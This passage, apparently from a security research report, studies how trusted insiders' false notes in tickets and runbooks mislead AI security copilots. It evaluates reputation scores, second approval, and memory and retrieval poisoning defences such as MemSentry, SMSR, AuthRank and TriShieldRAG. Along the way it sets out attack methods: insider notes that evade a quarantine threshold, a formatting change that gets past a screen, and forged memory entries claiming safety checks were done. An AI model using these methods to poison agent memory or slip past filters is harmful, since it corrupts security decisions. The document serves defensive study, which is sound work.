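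The same process could turn a false comment into a runbook entry. Suppose the agent calls the backup transfers suspicious and the administrator then falsely records that the company approved them. The agent could conclude that the runbook lacks an exception and draft one. An honest engineer might approve it, and the change history would show her name instead of the administrator's. *FixItFlow* (2026) describes software that builds whole troubleshooting guides from past incident data, which could make it even harder to trace a false statement to the person who first made it.

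Some companies may let an agent write under an employee's account. A note with the employee's name on it could then have come from the employee, an intruder or the agent, and the employee could blame either of the other two. None of the studies here covers that arrangement, so we don't know how often it would confuse an investigation. If companies gave each agent its own account and kept its drafts alongside the final text, investigators could at least see which words a person had changed.

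### Signs that separate intent from error

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the evidence. It multiplies the odds that a false note was deliberate, as they stood before anyone looked at the records, by a ratio:

*odds after = odds before × P(records | intent) ÷ P(records | error)*

An investigator can compare the chance of finding these particular records if the author lied with the chance of finding them if he made a mistake. When a lie copies a common mistake, the two chances are nearly equal, so the records barely change the odds that he lied. Those odds start low because honest mistakes are so common. The investigator therefore needs records that would be much more likely if the author had lied than if he had made a mistake.

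Honest mistakes tend to scatter, while a thief's false notes should cluster around whatever he is stealing. Suppose that for every dishonest administrator who writes three false notes, 500 honest ones write three wrong notes, and that each administrator runs 20 servers. If honest mistakes fell at random across the servers, all three would concern the same server for 1 honest administrator in 400, or about 1.25 of the 500. If the dishonest administrator's notes all concerned one server, the chance that the writer of three such notes lied would be about 44%, up from about 1 in 500.

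These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the honest mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. An administrator who wrongly believes that the company approved an outside address may repeat his error in a ticket, a runbook and a request for an exclusion. Different kinds of act are better evidence of deception than repeated statements. If he also shortened the server's log retention and removed the step about checking destinations, a single misunderstanding would be unlikely to explain all three.

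The timing would be suspicious if the administrator removed the destination check the day before the first transfer, especially if nobody had asked him to revise the page. A comment he wrote ten minutes after the alert would mean little, because answering alerts about his server is part of his job. A single comment also can't show the kind of pattern that witnesses described in the Thomas case.

Nearly everyone gains a little when an alert goes away, because nobody has to get up at night to deal with it. An investigator who suspects that a note is deliberately misleading therefore needs evidence that the administrator who wrote it gained something more specific, such as a payment, or proof that he rents the computer receiving the data. This evidence is usually outside the ticketing system, as Sharp's VPN purchase was, and a SOC may need lawyers or the police to obtain it. Finding no benefit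 does not clear the administrator, because he may have hidden the money.

A conflict between the note and what its author knew is probably the strongest sign of deceit, because it undermines the innocent explanation. Suppose the administrator says he thought the outside address belonged to the company's backup supplier. That would be hard to believe if he had emailed a colleague two weeks earlier to say that the supplier's contract had ended. The investigator has to show that this particular person knew, so a message he wrote himself is much stronger evidence than an announcement he may never have opened. He could have forgotten that the contract had ended, but that becomes a poor excuse if he also set up the new destination by hand.

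### One comment on one ticket

In another version of this case, the comment is the only evidence. The administrator wrote "These transfers are approved" during his normal shift, in reply to an alert about his own server. He made no other suspicious change, and nobody has found a payment or an earlier message that contradicts him. When the SOC questions him, he says he confused this server with another whose transfers the company had approved.

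The managers' denials count against the comment, but they would be the same whether he lied or was confused. If another server has approved transfers to a similar address, his story is reasonable, though a careful liar could have chosen it for that reason. Neither a person nor a copilot can tell whether he lied by analyzing the sentence further, because someone who was honestly confused could have written the same thing.

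The SOC could still look for new evidence by searching for the computer that received the data, or by watching whether the administrator makes a similar "mistake" after colleagues have corrected him. If it finds nothing, the investigator should record that the comment was false and that its author's intent is unknown.

Future notes would leave less room for doubt if they had to name the approver, the destination and the date the approval ends, because colleagues could check all three. The administrator could still lie, but he would find it harder to explain why he named a manager who had approved nothing.

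## Why a good reputation says little about a trusted author's next note

When the SOC cannot tell from the records whether the administrator lied, it may rely on what it knows about him. He has run the backup server for six years, and his comments have nearly always been right. Some filters for AI assistants, such as MemSentry, use a trust score in much the same way. His track record is good evidence about most of what he will write but poor evidence about the one note he has a reason to falsify.

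### Author, permission and truth

A trust score can merge three separate questions about a note:

- Did the person named on the note write it?
- Did that person have permission to write there?
- Is the statement true?

A digital signature helps establish who wrote a comment. The administrator signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that text. The ticketing system's access list shows whether he had permission to post it. Neither check shows whether the company approved the transfers.

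| Who wrote the comment | Named author? | Permission? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administrator, who is right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The administrator, who is mistaken | Yes | Yes | No |
| The administrator, who is lying | Yes | Yes | No |
| An intruder on his account | No | The account has it, the intruder doesn't | No |

Suppose a filter gives each note up to 30 points for a verified login, 30 for the author's role and 40 for his past record. A senior administrator might get 95 points for every note he writes. The score doesn't depend on what the note says, so a true note about one server and a false note about another would both get 95.

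Provenance has the same limit, even in a defence such as RAGShield, which weighs documents by their recorded origin. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested filters for poisoned documents but excluded "the veracity of a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance" from their study. That is reasonable for a study of filters, but it leaves out falsehoods like the administrator's comment.

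### How past behaviour becomes a score

Reputation systems developed in online marketplaces and file-sharing networks, where strangers had to decide whom to deal with. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, divides such a system into three parts. The first is a formula that turns feedback into a number, for example by adding one point for each good rating and subtracting one for each bad rating. The second is a procedure that collects the ratings and applies the formula, and the third delivers the result to whoever needs it. The feedback can come from people or from automatic observations, such as whether a computer forwarded data as it was supposed to.

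Hoffman and colleagues judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict future behaviour, which depends heavily on the feedback it receives. A buyer on eBay knows whether the parcel arrived, but an analyst who closes an alert because of an administrator's comment usually never learns whether the comment was true. If the system counts every closure that nobody later reopens as a success, a false comment will raise the administrator's score.

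A trusted administrator may have earned his reputation by correctly diagnosing full disks and failed updates, which shows that he knows his servers. That record is much weaker evidence that he wouldn't lie for money, because he may never have had the chance before.

### Behaving well and then cheating

Hoffman and colleagues call attackers "traitors" if they behave honestly until they have a good reputation and then abuse it. (Ben Salem and colleagues use the word for any malicious insider.) A reputation system is vulnerable to attackers who build up a reputation first if it relies on long-term history and gives recent actions no extra weight. An administrator with 999 accurate comments and one false one would still score 99.9% in a system that took a simple average.

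In an "on-off" attack, the attacker behaves honestly most of the time and cheats occasionally. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) describes this as difficult to detect promptly. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes two other attacks that fit the backup server case well. In the first, a seller behaves honestly in small sales and then cheats in a large one, which works if the score ignores the value of each sale. The administrator could likewise earn trust with a hundred comments about trivial faults and then mislead readers with one about data leaving the company. In the second, a seller who no longer needs a good reputation exploits it all at once and leaves the market, and an administrator who has secretly decided to resign is in the same position.

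*Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) simulates how much the order of an attacker's good and bad behaviour matters. In the model, 400 users pass on what they know about the attacker to their contacts. A user refuses to deal with him once the cheats that user knows about outnumber the good deals by more than four.

An attacker who mixed good deals and cheats at random gained only about one extra cheat for each good deal. An attacker did much better by doing all the good deals first, waiting for the news to spread, and then cheating as fast as possible. With 64 good deals, a fast enough attacker approached the theoretical maximum of 400 × (64 + 4 + 1) = 27,600 cheats, while one with no good deals could manage at most 2,000. Every user counted the same 64 good deals in the attacker's favour, but at first only the victim knew about each cheat.

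An attacker could come close to the maximum only by acting much faster than users passed on news. Sirur and Muller think this may be unrealistic where users communicate quickly, but certainly possible where news takes hours, days or weeks to travel. They also warn that their results may not apply directly to systems that keep all ratings in one place, as a ticketing system could. But a central record removes only the delay in spreading bad news that somebody already has, and it probably takes longer for anyone to discover that a note is false. The administrator doesn't have to act quickly in the meantime, because the copilot can apply his comment every night.

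### The xz backdoor

The best-known real case of this kind involved XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems use. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's code history, emails and discussions.

In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan proposed a small first change. Over the next two years he reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and announced new versions. Most of his contributions were to documentation and translations, which take less effort and get less scrutiny than code. In May and June 2022 other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to let more people run the project. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan "will have a bigger role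 in the future". By December Jia Tan was publishing releases.

He used this position to plant a backdoor in version 5.6.0, released in February 2024. On the targeted systems, it would have let anyone with a particular private key get past the remote login check. He hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data, which a compression program normally needs. The script that unpacked the code was in the release package but not in the shared code repository, so a volunteer who read only the repository would have missed it. When the backdoor caused errors in Valgrind, a tool for finding memory faults, he altered the test files and presented the change as a fix.

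In late March Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and traced the problem to XZ Utils. He thought Jia Tan was either directly involved or had been hacked, but he doubted the hacking because Jia Tan had publicly discussed the supposed fixes. The release had reached only test versions of the major Linux systems, and nobody is known to have used the backdoor.

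Jia Tan was probably a pseudonym, but the person behind the account made the changes and had permission to publish them. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious changes. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) credits Jia Tan with more than 500 patches across several projects, so a score based on his share of good changes would have been around 98% after the attack. Collin then had to review almost three years of work, because the eight changes had put all the others in doubt. A SOC that caught the administrator in one lie would likewise have to review his old notes.

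The Jia Tan case is weaker evidence about company staff, because the project apparently knew him only through his work online. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants in a government meeting on software supply chains stressed the importance of knowing who develops and supplies software. A verified legal name would have made the attack riskier for Jia Tan, and it does deter some people, but it did not deter Sharp or Williams, who stole from employers that knew their identities. A company administrator also doesn't need a two-year campaign to win trust, since he gets it by doing his job, and he may have been sincere until recently.

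### A worked example

In an invented example, people make 100,000 edits a year to a company's runbooks, wiki and tickets, and ten of these are misleading edits by established staff. The company lets a copilot read an edit only if its author's reputation score is high enough. This threshold passes 95% of the honest edits and also 95% of the misleading ones, because their authors have the same kind of record as everyone else. A second filter then checks the content of each remaining edit, catching 90% of misleading edits and wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

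| | Honest edits | Misleading edits | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 99,990 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Passed by the reputation threshold | about 94,990 | 9.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Then flagged by the content check | about 950 | about 8.6 | 1 in 112 |

By Bayes' rule, passing the threshold multiplies the odds that an edit is misleading by 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. A flag from the content check multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, which is why the share of misleading edits rises so much at that stage.

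If the company removed the threshold and ran the content check on all 100,000 edits, it would get about 1,009 flags, nine of them on misleading edits. The threshold therefore saves the reviewers about 50 flags a year. It also blocks one misleading edit every two years, but it keeps about 5,000 honest edits away from the copilot.

The result assumes that dishonest and honest staff have equally good scores. If only half of the misleading edits passed the threshold, their share would fall to about 1 in 19,000, a real improvement. The saboteurs CERT studied often showed worrying behaviour beforehand, though the government insiders it studied did so less often. The accuracy assumed for the content check is probably too high, since a lie about an approval can read exactly like a true statement. Even with these generous figures, reviewers would see about 18 flags a week and find a misleading edit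 roughly once every six weeks.

### What a reputation is good for

The same threshold looks far better if most attackers are strangers. If new or unknown accounts added 90 misleading edits a year and the threshold blocked 95% of those, the number of misleading edits reaching the content check would fall from 100 to 14, a cut of 86%. That is a strong reason for a company with an open wiki to keep the threshold. But the overall figure doesn't show that misleading edits from established staff would fall only from 10 to 9.5.

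Reputation may also help with a hijacked account if the score responds to changes in behaviour. If an intruder suddenly edits runbooks for servers the administrator has never worked on, the account's score could fall before anyone has proved a note false. This requires a record of the administrator's normal behaviour, and an honest administrator's score could also fall when their habits change.

Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, ran a simple search of public data from XZ Utils and 19 similar projects for fairly new contributors who had merged their own changes without review. It returned four of the 1,996 people who had proposed changes. One was Jia Tan, who had done this 24 times. The other three appeared to be honest, though one had done it 43 times. Nealon cleared them with other information, such as a verified employer or a meeting in person with the previous maintainer. Finding one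 attacker in four results is impressive, but the search would probably do worse against someone new, because Nealon designed it around what Jia Tan was already known to have done.

Reputation scores can also penalize repeated cheating. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated participants in a chip supply chain who behaved well for 500,000 transactions and badly for the next 500,000. They ended up with roughly the same scores as participants who had behaved badly from the start. *ReDS* (2012) found that switching back and forth gains an attacker little in a network where computers look up data through one another, because he must either stop attacking while he rebuilds his score or accept a low one. Scores worked well against repeated cheating in both studies, but the administrator may need to cheat only once.

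Kumar and Sahaym calculated how many confirmed attacks it takes to use up a good record. Their score keeps two totals for each source: *a*, the evidence from documents that a reviewer has confirmed as poisoned, and *b*, the evidence from those confirmed as harmless. It multiplies the odds that the source's next document is poisoned by

*κ = (a ÷ b) ÷ (π₀ ÷ (1 − π₀))*

where π₀ is the share of poisoned documents overall. A κ below 1 means the source is safer than average. With each newly confirmed document, *a* shrinks by 0.5% and *b* by 2% before the new evidence goes in, so old good behaviour fades faster than old bad behaviour.

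A source with a perfect record needed 19 confirmed poisonings in a row before κ returned to 1 when π₀ was 34.3%, the rate in their filter's calibration, and three when π₀ was 5%. For the rate of 1 in 10,000 used in the example above, the same formula gives one poisoning. A single false note would take an author with a perfect record past neutral to the largest penalty the system applies.

The formula takes no account of intent, so an honest administrator who once typed the wrong server name would get the same penalty. Kumar and Sahaym found that reviewers' mistakes can also hurt honest sources. At the higher π₀, an honest source lost its good standing if reviewers wrongly condemned 11.5% of its documents, and at the lower π₀, 1.3% was enough. Hoffman and colleagues note that a sensitive score also makes it easier for a group of attackers to ruin an honest person's reputation with false complaints.

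A score of this kind also drops only after somebody discovers that a note is false, and by then the SOC can remove the note. The lower score protects the SOC against the author's later notes, but it comes too late for the first false one.

### Clark and Wilson's alternative

Accountants have long dealt with trusted people who enter false records, usually by limiting what any one person can do. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought this approach into computer security. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which covers a meeting held that October to discuss the paper, they complained that earlier research had focused on the secrecy the military wanted and neglected the data integrity businesses needed. They held that integrity requires controls on authorised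 users as well as on outsiders.

Their policy has two main parts, supported by an audit trail. A *well-formed transaction* is a fixed procedure for changing data, so users cannot edit it however they like. Double-entry bookkeeping is the classic example, because each entry in one account needs a matching entry in another. *Separation of duty*, which CERT's reports later recommended, divides a task among several people. In purchasing, for example, one employee orders the goods, a second records their arrival and a third approves the payment, so nobody can easily pay a false invoice alone.

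A well-formed transaction keeps records consistent with one another, but a computer usually can't check whether they match the outside world. A false runbook exception, for example, can have every field filled in correctly. Separation of duty addresses this indirectly by having a second person, with their own view of the facts, take part before the record becomes official.

### A second approver for a runbook exception

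Suppose the administrator wants the backup server's runbook to tell analysts to dismiss alerts about the nightly transfers. Under a policy like Clark and Wilson's, it could work like this:

1. He fills in a form with the server, the outside address, the reason, the manager who approved the transfers and an end date. The current runbook stays in force.
2. The system chooses an approver from another team. The administrator has no say in the choice, and neither person manages the other.
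3. The approver looks up the manager in the staff directory, ignoring any phone number on the form, and asks whether she approved these transfers to this address. He also compares the address with the supplier's contract and the server's logs.
4. He records what he checked and whom he asked. If everything agrees, the system publishes the exception under both names.
5. The copilot can retrieve the exception until its end date. After that, analysts investigate the alert again unless someone renews the approval.

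The form and the end date make the transaction well formed. The phone call matters most because it traces the claim to its original source, as CERT's government report advised. The approver then doesn't have to decide whether the administrator is honest.

### Where second approval fails

Requiring a second person's approval fails if the two people are working together. Three employees colluded in the bill-cutting scheme in CERT's files, and the negotiator Martino had an accomplice at his own company. An intruder with two hijacked accounts can also act as both people. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random, so that conspirators are paired only by chance. If an administrator has one accomplice among 20 possible approvers, the chance of being assigned that accomplice is 5%. If the administrator can withdraw the request and try again, ten attempts raise the chance to about 40%,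 so the system should keep the same approver for a resubmitted request.

Approvers may also sign without checking, as CERT's IT report warned. Nearly every request they see will be legitimate, and after a few hundred, calling the manager to check will feel like a waste of time. An approver who thinks "he's run that server for six years" is relying on the administrator's reputation, which the process was meant to avoid. A SOC could occasionally test approvers with a false request to see whether they call the manager.

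Even a careful approver can check the wrong thing. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes review by several people, instead of trust in a single maintainer, to guard against attacks like the one on XZ Utils. But two honest reviewers could have approved everything in the shared repository without seeing the script in the release package. The paper also proposes running each module in an isolated environment to see what it does, which might have helped more. In the backup server example, the approver would still need to call the manager, even after a second reading of the form.

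Emergencies create another gap, because an administrator may need to silence an alert before anyone else is awake if a flood of alerts is hiding a real attack. A company can let him do this alone for 24 hours and require a review the next day. It should keep the temporary exception out of the copilot's stored notes, or the copilot may keep using the reason for it after it expires. Attackers can also create the emergency, as two administrators in CERT's files did when they damaged systems and then helped repair them.

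Workload is probably the hardest problem. At ten minutes each, approving all 100,000 edits in the example would take nearly 17,000 hours a year, the work of about ten full-time staff. It would also slow down honest people, and Przymus and Durieux warn that volunteer projects may lose good contributors if they examine every change too closely. A SOC could limit second approval to notes that stop an alert about data leaving the company, shorten log retention or remove a check. If there were 500 such notes a year, approving them at half an hour each would take 250 hours.

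The administrator could then avoid the form and write "These transfers are approved" in a ticket comment, as he did originally. To close that gap, the SOC could let the copilot cite unapproved comments as leads but not close alerts based on them. Some harmless alerts would stay open longer, and analysts would have to do more of the work the company bought the copilot to do.

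## Tests of filters that score the author

Several automated filters give a note credit for who wrote it when deciding whether an AI system may store or use it. In *MemSentry*, Roy and Basu (2026) tested one such filter on notes from both verified insiders and outsiders. MemSentry checks each note before an AI agent saves it to long-term memory, the facts and instructions that the agent consults in later sessions. It accepts the note, holds it for a person to review, or quarantines it (blocks and isolates it). In the tests, it quarantined every attack from outside the company and none of those from verified insiders.

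### What MemSentry measures

Roy and Basu consider two kinds of attacker. The outsider can send emails and other messages but can't log in as an employee. The insider is a malicious employee or an intruder using an employee's account, and either one passes the identity check. In one of their examples, an insider tells the agent to give low priority to alerts about his own service accounts, however severe the alerts.

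The filter works out five quantities for each note, all between 0 and 1:

- *Source trust* (T) is 0 for an unknown outsider and 1 for a verified employee. It is 0.5 for an outsider who has proved his identity, or for an internal source that hasn't.
- *Semantic risk* (r) measures how dangerous the content looks. A text classifier puts the note in a category with a fixed value, such as 0.05 for a schedule, 0.10 for an operational fact and 0.80 for suppressing alerts. Classifiers trained on examples produce a blended value instead.
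- *Access risk* (A) is the share of the affected systems that the author has no authority over, with more weight on critical systems.
- *Attack radius* (B) is the share of all the company's systems that the note could affect, including those that depend on the systems it names.
- *Projected damage* (D) estimates how far the note would weaken the company's security if the agent stored it.

In simplified notation, the formula for a potentially harmful note is:

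*risk = 0.25(1 − T) + 0.30r + 0.20A + 0.15D + 0.10B*

*D = 5 × r × p × (1 − T) × B × (1 + A), up to a maximum of 1*

Here p is 0.3 for a temporary note, 0.6 for one with a set end date and 1 for one that lasts indefinitely.

The filter quarantines any note with a risk of 0.70 or more, and any note from an unknown outsider, whatever its content. It accepts a note only if the risk is 0.30 or less, the author is trusted and has authority over the systems concerned, and the classifier labels the content harmless. It sends most other notes to review, along with otherwise harmless notes about highly critical systems.

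### Why an insider's note cannot reach the quarantine threshold

A verified employee has T = 1, so 1 − T is zero. This removes both the first term of the risk formula and the projected damage, because the filter multiplies each by 1 − T. The three remaining terms can total at most 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60. If the employee has authority over every system involved, the access term is also zero and the maximum falls to 0.40.

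The limits in the experiment were lower still. The trained classifiers could give a semantic risk of at most 0.90, and the most connected system could affect only 60% of the network. With those classifiers, an insider's note could score at most 0.53, or 0.33 if he was fully authorised.

Suppose someone asks the agent to indefinitely ignore alerts about the backup server's nightly transfers. The server and the systems that depend on it make up 4 of the company's 20 systems. The table compares an unknown outsider with the server's administrator.

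| Term | Unknown outsider | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the source | 0.25 | 0 |
| Semantic risk, 0.30 × 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Access risk | 0.20 | 0 |
| Projected damage | 0.15 | 0 |
| Attack radius, 0.10 × 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Risk** | **0.86** | **0.26** |

The two notes have the same text, so the whole difference of 0.60 comes from the author. The administrator's score is below the 0.30 limit for acceptance, and his note still goes to review only because the classifier identified it as an attempt to suppress alerts.

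In the original ticket, the administrator wrote only that the company had approved the transfers and didn't mention alerts. A classifier could easily label this as an ordinary operational fact. The risk would then be 0.05, and the filter would accept the note unless the backup server counted as highly critical.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. At 0.25, the filter would quarantine the administrator's request to ignore alerts, but it would also quarantine a harmless note about the server's schedule from an internal program that hadn't proved its identity and had no authority there. That note would score about 0.37. Taking trust out of the damage calculation would raise the score of the administrator's request only to 0.38.

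The damage calculation also seems to confuse how likely a note is to be false with how much harm a false note would do. Trust in the author may be a reason to lower the first estimate, but not the second. If the SOC ignores the theft, the company loses the same data whoever wrote the note, and people are more likely to act on a note from the administrator.

### The thousand scenarios and four classifiers

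After settling the filter's design, Roy and Basu had GPT-4 write 1,000 test notes: 400 harmless notes, 300 security-sensitive requests that deserved review, and 300 attacks. The attacks were split evenly among six types, including alert suppression, false claims of authority and attempts to override policy. In the test scenario, 700 notes came from authenticated employees and 300 from unauthenticated outsiders. The imaginary company had 20 systems with randomly chosen connections and ten users, three of whom had access to nearly everything.

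The researchers used 700 notes to train the classifiers that needed training and kept 300 for testing. They compared four methods:

1. Regex looks for fixed patterns of text and needs no training.
2. TF-IDF + SVM counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and learns a boundary between the classes.
3. SBERT + LR turns each note into an embedding and trains a simple statistical classifier on the result.
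4. SetFit starts from the same embedding model but adjusts the model itself to the training notes.

| Classifier | All test notes handled correctly | Review notes handled correctly | Review notes from a fully authorised insider | Near-identical pairs resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 78.3% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 1 of 10 |
| TF-IDF + SVM | 88.0% | 62.2% | 66.7% | 3 of 10 |
| SBERT + LR | 91.7% | 72.2% | 91.0% | 0 of 10 |
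| SetFit | 76.7% | 22.2% | 2.7% | 0 of 10 |

The filter caught every external attack with all four classifiers, but it would have caught them without any classifier because it quarantines everything from an unknown outsider. It would also quarantine a harmless message from an unknown supplier.

### How many insider notes reach a reviewer

Roy and Basu reply that they never meant the filter to quarantine insiders' notes. They designed it with a "deliberate fail-to-review behavior", in which a person decides what to do with a trusted employee's suspicious note. There is a good case for this, because employees write many odd but legitimate notes, and blocking them automatically would delay honest work. A reviewer can also phone the manager who supposedly approved the transfers, which a text classifier can't do, but only if the filter sends the reviewer the note.

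The researchers tested this by treating all 1,000 notes as the work of one verified insider and raising the share of systems he had authority over from none to all. With no authority, everything he wrote went to review, including the 400 harmless notes. With full authority, the filter accepted about 99% of the harmless notes. Whether it sent the 300 notes that deserved review to a person then depended almost entirely on the classifier. It sent 273 of them with SBERT + LR and 8 with SetFit, and accepted the rest because it couldn't quarantine them.

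Those figures cover borderline requests. For the 300 attacks, the published results show that the filter quarantined none, but not how many it sent to review and how many, if any, it accepted. Roy and Basu write that all dangerous insider content goes to review, but another of their tests is evidence against this.

That test used ten pairs of notes written to have nearly the same wording but different security implications. Two of the 20 notes deserved quarantine. The filter sent both to review with Regex or SBERT + LR, but accepted both with TF-IDF + SVM or SetFit.

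No classifier handled both notes correctly in more than three pairs. The filter sent 19 of the 20 notes to review with SBERT + LR and accepted 19 with SetFit, so neither classifier could distinguish between the notes in a pair. SBERT + LR's mistakes were safer but made more work for reviewers.

In one pair, an engineer asks the agent to remember a new importance rating for a server, and only one version has the asset owner's approval attached. A better classifier would probably learn to detect this difference. It would still have to accept the approval as genuine, and the backup server's administrator is lying about the approval.

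The 91% for SBERT + LR may be too high, because the insider test included the 700 notes used for training. All the data were synthetic. A single language model wrote the 1,000 notes to a specification, so they are probably tidier than real tickets. Nearly a third were attacks, far more than a SOC would expect. No human reviewers took part, so we don't know how many dangerous notes a reviewer would have rejected. The limits of 0.60 and 0.40 follow from the published weights, so they don't depend on the data. Roy and Basu call insider defence "an important open challenge" and suggest stricter content rules and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

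### Signed notes from authorised writers

A system can also sign every note that arrives through the normal route and ignore the rest. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested this on a simulated company assistant that answered 15 questions on topics such as expense limits, data retention and incident response. The server used a secret key to attach a code to each legitimate note, and nobody without the key could produce a valid code.

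With signing, an attacker who had got into the database and inserted notes directly never succeeded, down from a success rate of 93–100%. An attacker who was a legitimate user still succeeded 93–100% of the time, because the server signed his false notes like anyone else's.

Sharma therefore added a second defence to handle attacks by authorised users. The system retrieves up to 20 signed notes, and a language model answers from five picked at random. The system repeats this five times and takes the majority verdict. A single false note among 20 has a 25% chance of being in any one sample, and it must be in at least three of the five samples to win the vote. The chance of that is 10.4%, and the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials.

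The protection weakened quickly with fewer genuine notes or more false ones. Against ten genuine notes, attacks with one false note succeeded 37.8% of the time, and attacks with three succeeded 92.7% of the time, or 96.2% when the attacker varied the wording.

This is a problem for the backup server because every closure based on the administrator's comment would add another signed copy of his claim. After a few nights, the false notes could outnumber any honest ones on the subject.

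Random sampling also leaves out true notes. If an honest administrator had written the only explanation of the transfers, his note would be missing from three quarters of the samples too. Overall, the share of ordinary questions answered correctly in the experiment fell modestly, from 90% to 85%.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) supports the same conclusion about signatures in a different setting. The attacker controlled a software component that was allowed to write to an agent's memory, and used it to record falsely that the agent had already carried out a required safety check. On two GPT-4o models, reworded versions of these notes succeeded about 99% of the time with signatures and 99–100% without. On a smaller Llama model, they succeeded 44% of the time either way.

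Their own defence keeps a separate log of the checks the agent has carried out, and only the agent's trusted code can write to it. If a check is marked as done in a note, the agent may skip it only if it is also recorded in the log. In their tests, no attack succeeded against this defence, and it blocked no legitimate work. But it protects only the decisions that developers connect to the log.

The method suits claims about what the agent has done, but the administrator's comment is about what a manager decided. A company could adapt the method by having managers record approvals in a system the administrator can't write to. The copilot would then rely on a claimed approval only if it appeared in that system.

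### Systems that rank documents by source

Other defences allow any document into the collection but prefer trusted sources when choosing what the model reads. The simplest version, which *MemPoison* (2026) includes as a baseline, multiplies each note's relevance by a trust weight for its source.

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) presents a more elaborate version for threat intelligence, the reports that security companies and others publish about attackers. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines source trust with two other defences for general question answering. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests a trust penalty in an agent's memory. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on UK building rules, uses a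 list of approved documents.

| Study | Attacker in the tests | Trusted author tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and Basu | Unknown outsider, and verified insider | Yes |
| Sharma | Database intruder, and legitimate user | Yes |
| Rahman and Kim | Hijacked component with permission to write | Yes, but the writer was software |
| Jia and colleagues | Outsider who publishes false reports and doesn't know about the scoring | No |
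| Mohanty and colleagues | Outsider who adds documents, with or without knowledge of the defence | No |
| Karunanidhi | Outsider who writes through untrusted channels | No |
| He | Someone who can add documents but not to the approved list | No |

### AuthRank

AuthRank adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports often lack formal citations, so a language model compares pairs of documents and links the newer one to the older one if it seems to continue the same discussion. A document gains authority from these links and loses some as it ages. The system then adds the average authority of the author's earlier documents. For each question, it finds twice as many relevant documents as it needs and keeps the half with the most authority.

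Jia and colleagues tested the filter on a public set of questions, with one to five false documents planted for each. In most cases accuracy rose by about 10–15%. The data had no authors or dates, so this test couldn't show whether the author score helped.

AuthRank was also given five small tests on questions about known hacking groups, with ten false passages for each. The system answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only false passages. In another test, an attacker's blog post described a malicious web domain as harmless and advised readers to suppress alerts about it. The model called the domain benign without AuthRank but declined to give a verdict when AuthRank was used. That result is useful for a SOC, but it comes from a single invented post by an author with no standing.

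A false report from an established author would inherit the average authority of his earlier reports, giving him an advantage. Jia and colleagues leave attacks on the authority score to future work, including impersonating a trusted author and building up authority dishonestly. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which describes a trust-based defence for memory shared between AI agents, identifies the writer who builds trust and then poisons the memory as the hardest attacker to detect.

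A ticketing system could make this worse. Each closure that repeated the administrator's claim would be newer than his comment and agree with it, so AuthRank could count the closure as support. His comment would then gain authority every night the copilot relied on it. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from how the system creates links. Genuinely new reports have the opposite problem, because nothing supports them yet and their authors may be unknown to the system.

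### TriShieldRAG

TriShieldRAG first screens the text of each document for signs of tampering. It then scores the remaining documents by source and content, and finally has three language models vote on the answer. The second stage uses this formula:

*trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance*

Consistency measures how much wording a document shares with the others retrieved. Provenance is 1.0 for a trusted source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one labelled as poisoned. The system drops any document whose overall score is below 0.35. A document from a trusted source always scores at least 0.45, so this stage can never drop it, even if it shares no wording with the other documents and is irrelevant to the question.

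Mohanty and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the system won't discard good documents, provided no attacker has faked the source label. The backup server's administrator wouldn't need to fake the label. In the experiments, the researchers labelled the planted documents as poisoned in advance, which they acknowledge is probably unrealistic, since the defence is meant to identify such documents.

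On one large set of questions, the full system cut attack success from 79% to 1%. The first stage accounted for nearly all of that reduction, and the attacker could get past it by changing only the planted documents' formatting. Attack success was then 62% with the defence and 56% without it. On a second set of questions, it was 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

The final vote gave little protection because all three models read the same documents. When all five retrieved documents were false, the models' average agreement was 0.96 and the system gave the attacker's answer to 99 of 100 questions. If the administrator's comment is the only document about the transfers, asking two more models to read it is unlikely to help. Mohanty and colleagues' study excludes insiders who edit existing documents and points to RAGShield for that problem.

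### Trust penalties in an agent's memory

Karunanidhi planted false statements, with no hidden commands, in the memory of an AI assistant. They made up 1.2% of the collection and reduced the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A screen that checked the content of new notes accepted all 360 false ones. The memory system also ranked notes from untrusted channels lower, but at its original setting this penalty worked no better than no defence.

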